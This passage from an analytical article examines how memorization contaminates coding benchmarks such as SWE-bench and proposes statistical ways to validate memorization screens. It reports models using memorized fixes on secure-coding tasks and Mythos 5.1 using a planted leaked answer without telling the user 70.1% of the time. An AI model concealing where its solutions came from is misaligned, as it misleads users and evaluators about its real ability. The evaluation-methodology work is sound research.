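| 430, also without the 10 memorized tasks | 315 (73.3%) | 388 (90.2%) | 17.0 |

The false positives lower both scores, but they lower the older model's score more, which widens the lead and hides the effect of memorization. If the newer model solved the 10 memorized tasks only because it had memorized them, its true lead is 73 tasks out of 500, or 14.6 points. Yet the screen raised the lead from 16.6 to 17.0 points, even though it found every memorized task. A lead that remains after screening can therefore still come partly from memorization, even if the screen misses nothing.

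### What developers have reported since

*SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 described excluding flagged SWE-bench tasks from the headline scores. The system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from June 2026, instead refer readers to the screen in the Mythos Preview card. The same method may work for the newer models, but the earlier results don't apply to them, because they have different training data and write different patches. Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro. In April, it said the benchmark's reference solutions had not leaked publicly, while the Sonnet 5 card calls the leakage "reduced".

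Endor Labs, a software-security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks from its own secure-coding benchmark. It concluded that the model had cheated on 38 of them (19%), almost always by using fixes memorized from its training data, and said that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this. The figure is only as reliable as the company's method for telling recalled fixes from ones the model worked out itself.

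By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its results, as OpenAI had done in February. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still gives scores for SWE-bench Pro and two other versions, but its section on them mentions no memorization screen. The card also adds DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, on which Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. But Anthropic found that DeepSWE's hidden tests were often written for one solution and rejected some other valid ones.

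Even recent tasks may overlap with the training data. ArXivMath is a set of problems based on new mathematics papers. To avoid contamination, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on problems from March and April 2026. It tested Mythos 5.1 on problems from June, the month of that model's knowledge cutoff. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, and Anthropic says it has not checked whether the papers were in the training data.

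Anthropic also placed existing fixes where Claude models could find them during coding tasks, such as in a newer copy of a software package. It reports that Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The test covers answers that a model looks up rather than recalls from training, but it suggests that evaluators can't rely on a model to disclose where a solution came from.

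### How to validate a screen

To measure a screen's accuracy, developers need patches for which they know whether the model trained on the task's solution. A developer could adapt Singh's *LeakScale* design by training two copies of a model, each on the solutions to a different random half of several hundred new coding tasks. Both copies would attempt all the tasks, and an auditor would examine their patches without knowing which copy wrote them.

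If the auditor flags a patch from the copy that hadn't seen that task's solution, the flag is a false positive. Misses are harder to count, because a model may have seen a solution without remembering it. The clearest cases are tasks that the exposed copy solves reliably and the unexposed copy almost never solves. If the auditor doesn't flag the exposed copy's patch on such a task, it has probably missed a memorized solution.

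The test should also resemble the ways models encounter solutions in real training data. Some solutions should appear once and others many times. Some should appear word for word, and others only in discussions that reveal one decisive detail. The developer should then continue training the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which hid most traces of the leak in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

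With both error rates, the developer could estimate how many tasks the model had really memorized:

share memorized = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of memorized tasks that a screen flags. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the two rates when the screen flags 12% of a benchmark.

| False positive rate | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 90% |
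|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 19% | 12% |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 2.5% |

The same 12% could mean that the model had memorized more than a third of the benchmark or almost none of it. The rates also have to be measured precisely. If the auditor wrongly flags 10 of 200 unexposed tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2% to 9%.

Measuring only false positives requires no extra training. A developer can run the screen on bugs that appeared after the model's training data ended, with the network closed, and count how many patches the screen flags. Programmers who haven't seen the fixes could also solve some of the old tasks. Comparing their patches with the gold patches would show how much overlap a competent solver produces, which the auditor currently has to judge for itself. This would be especially useful for short fixes like the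 one for the username bug, because many programmers may write exactly the same line.
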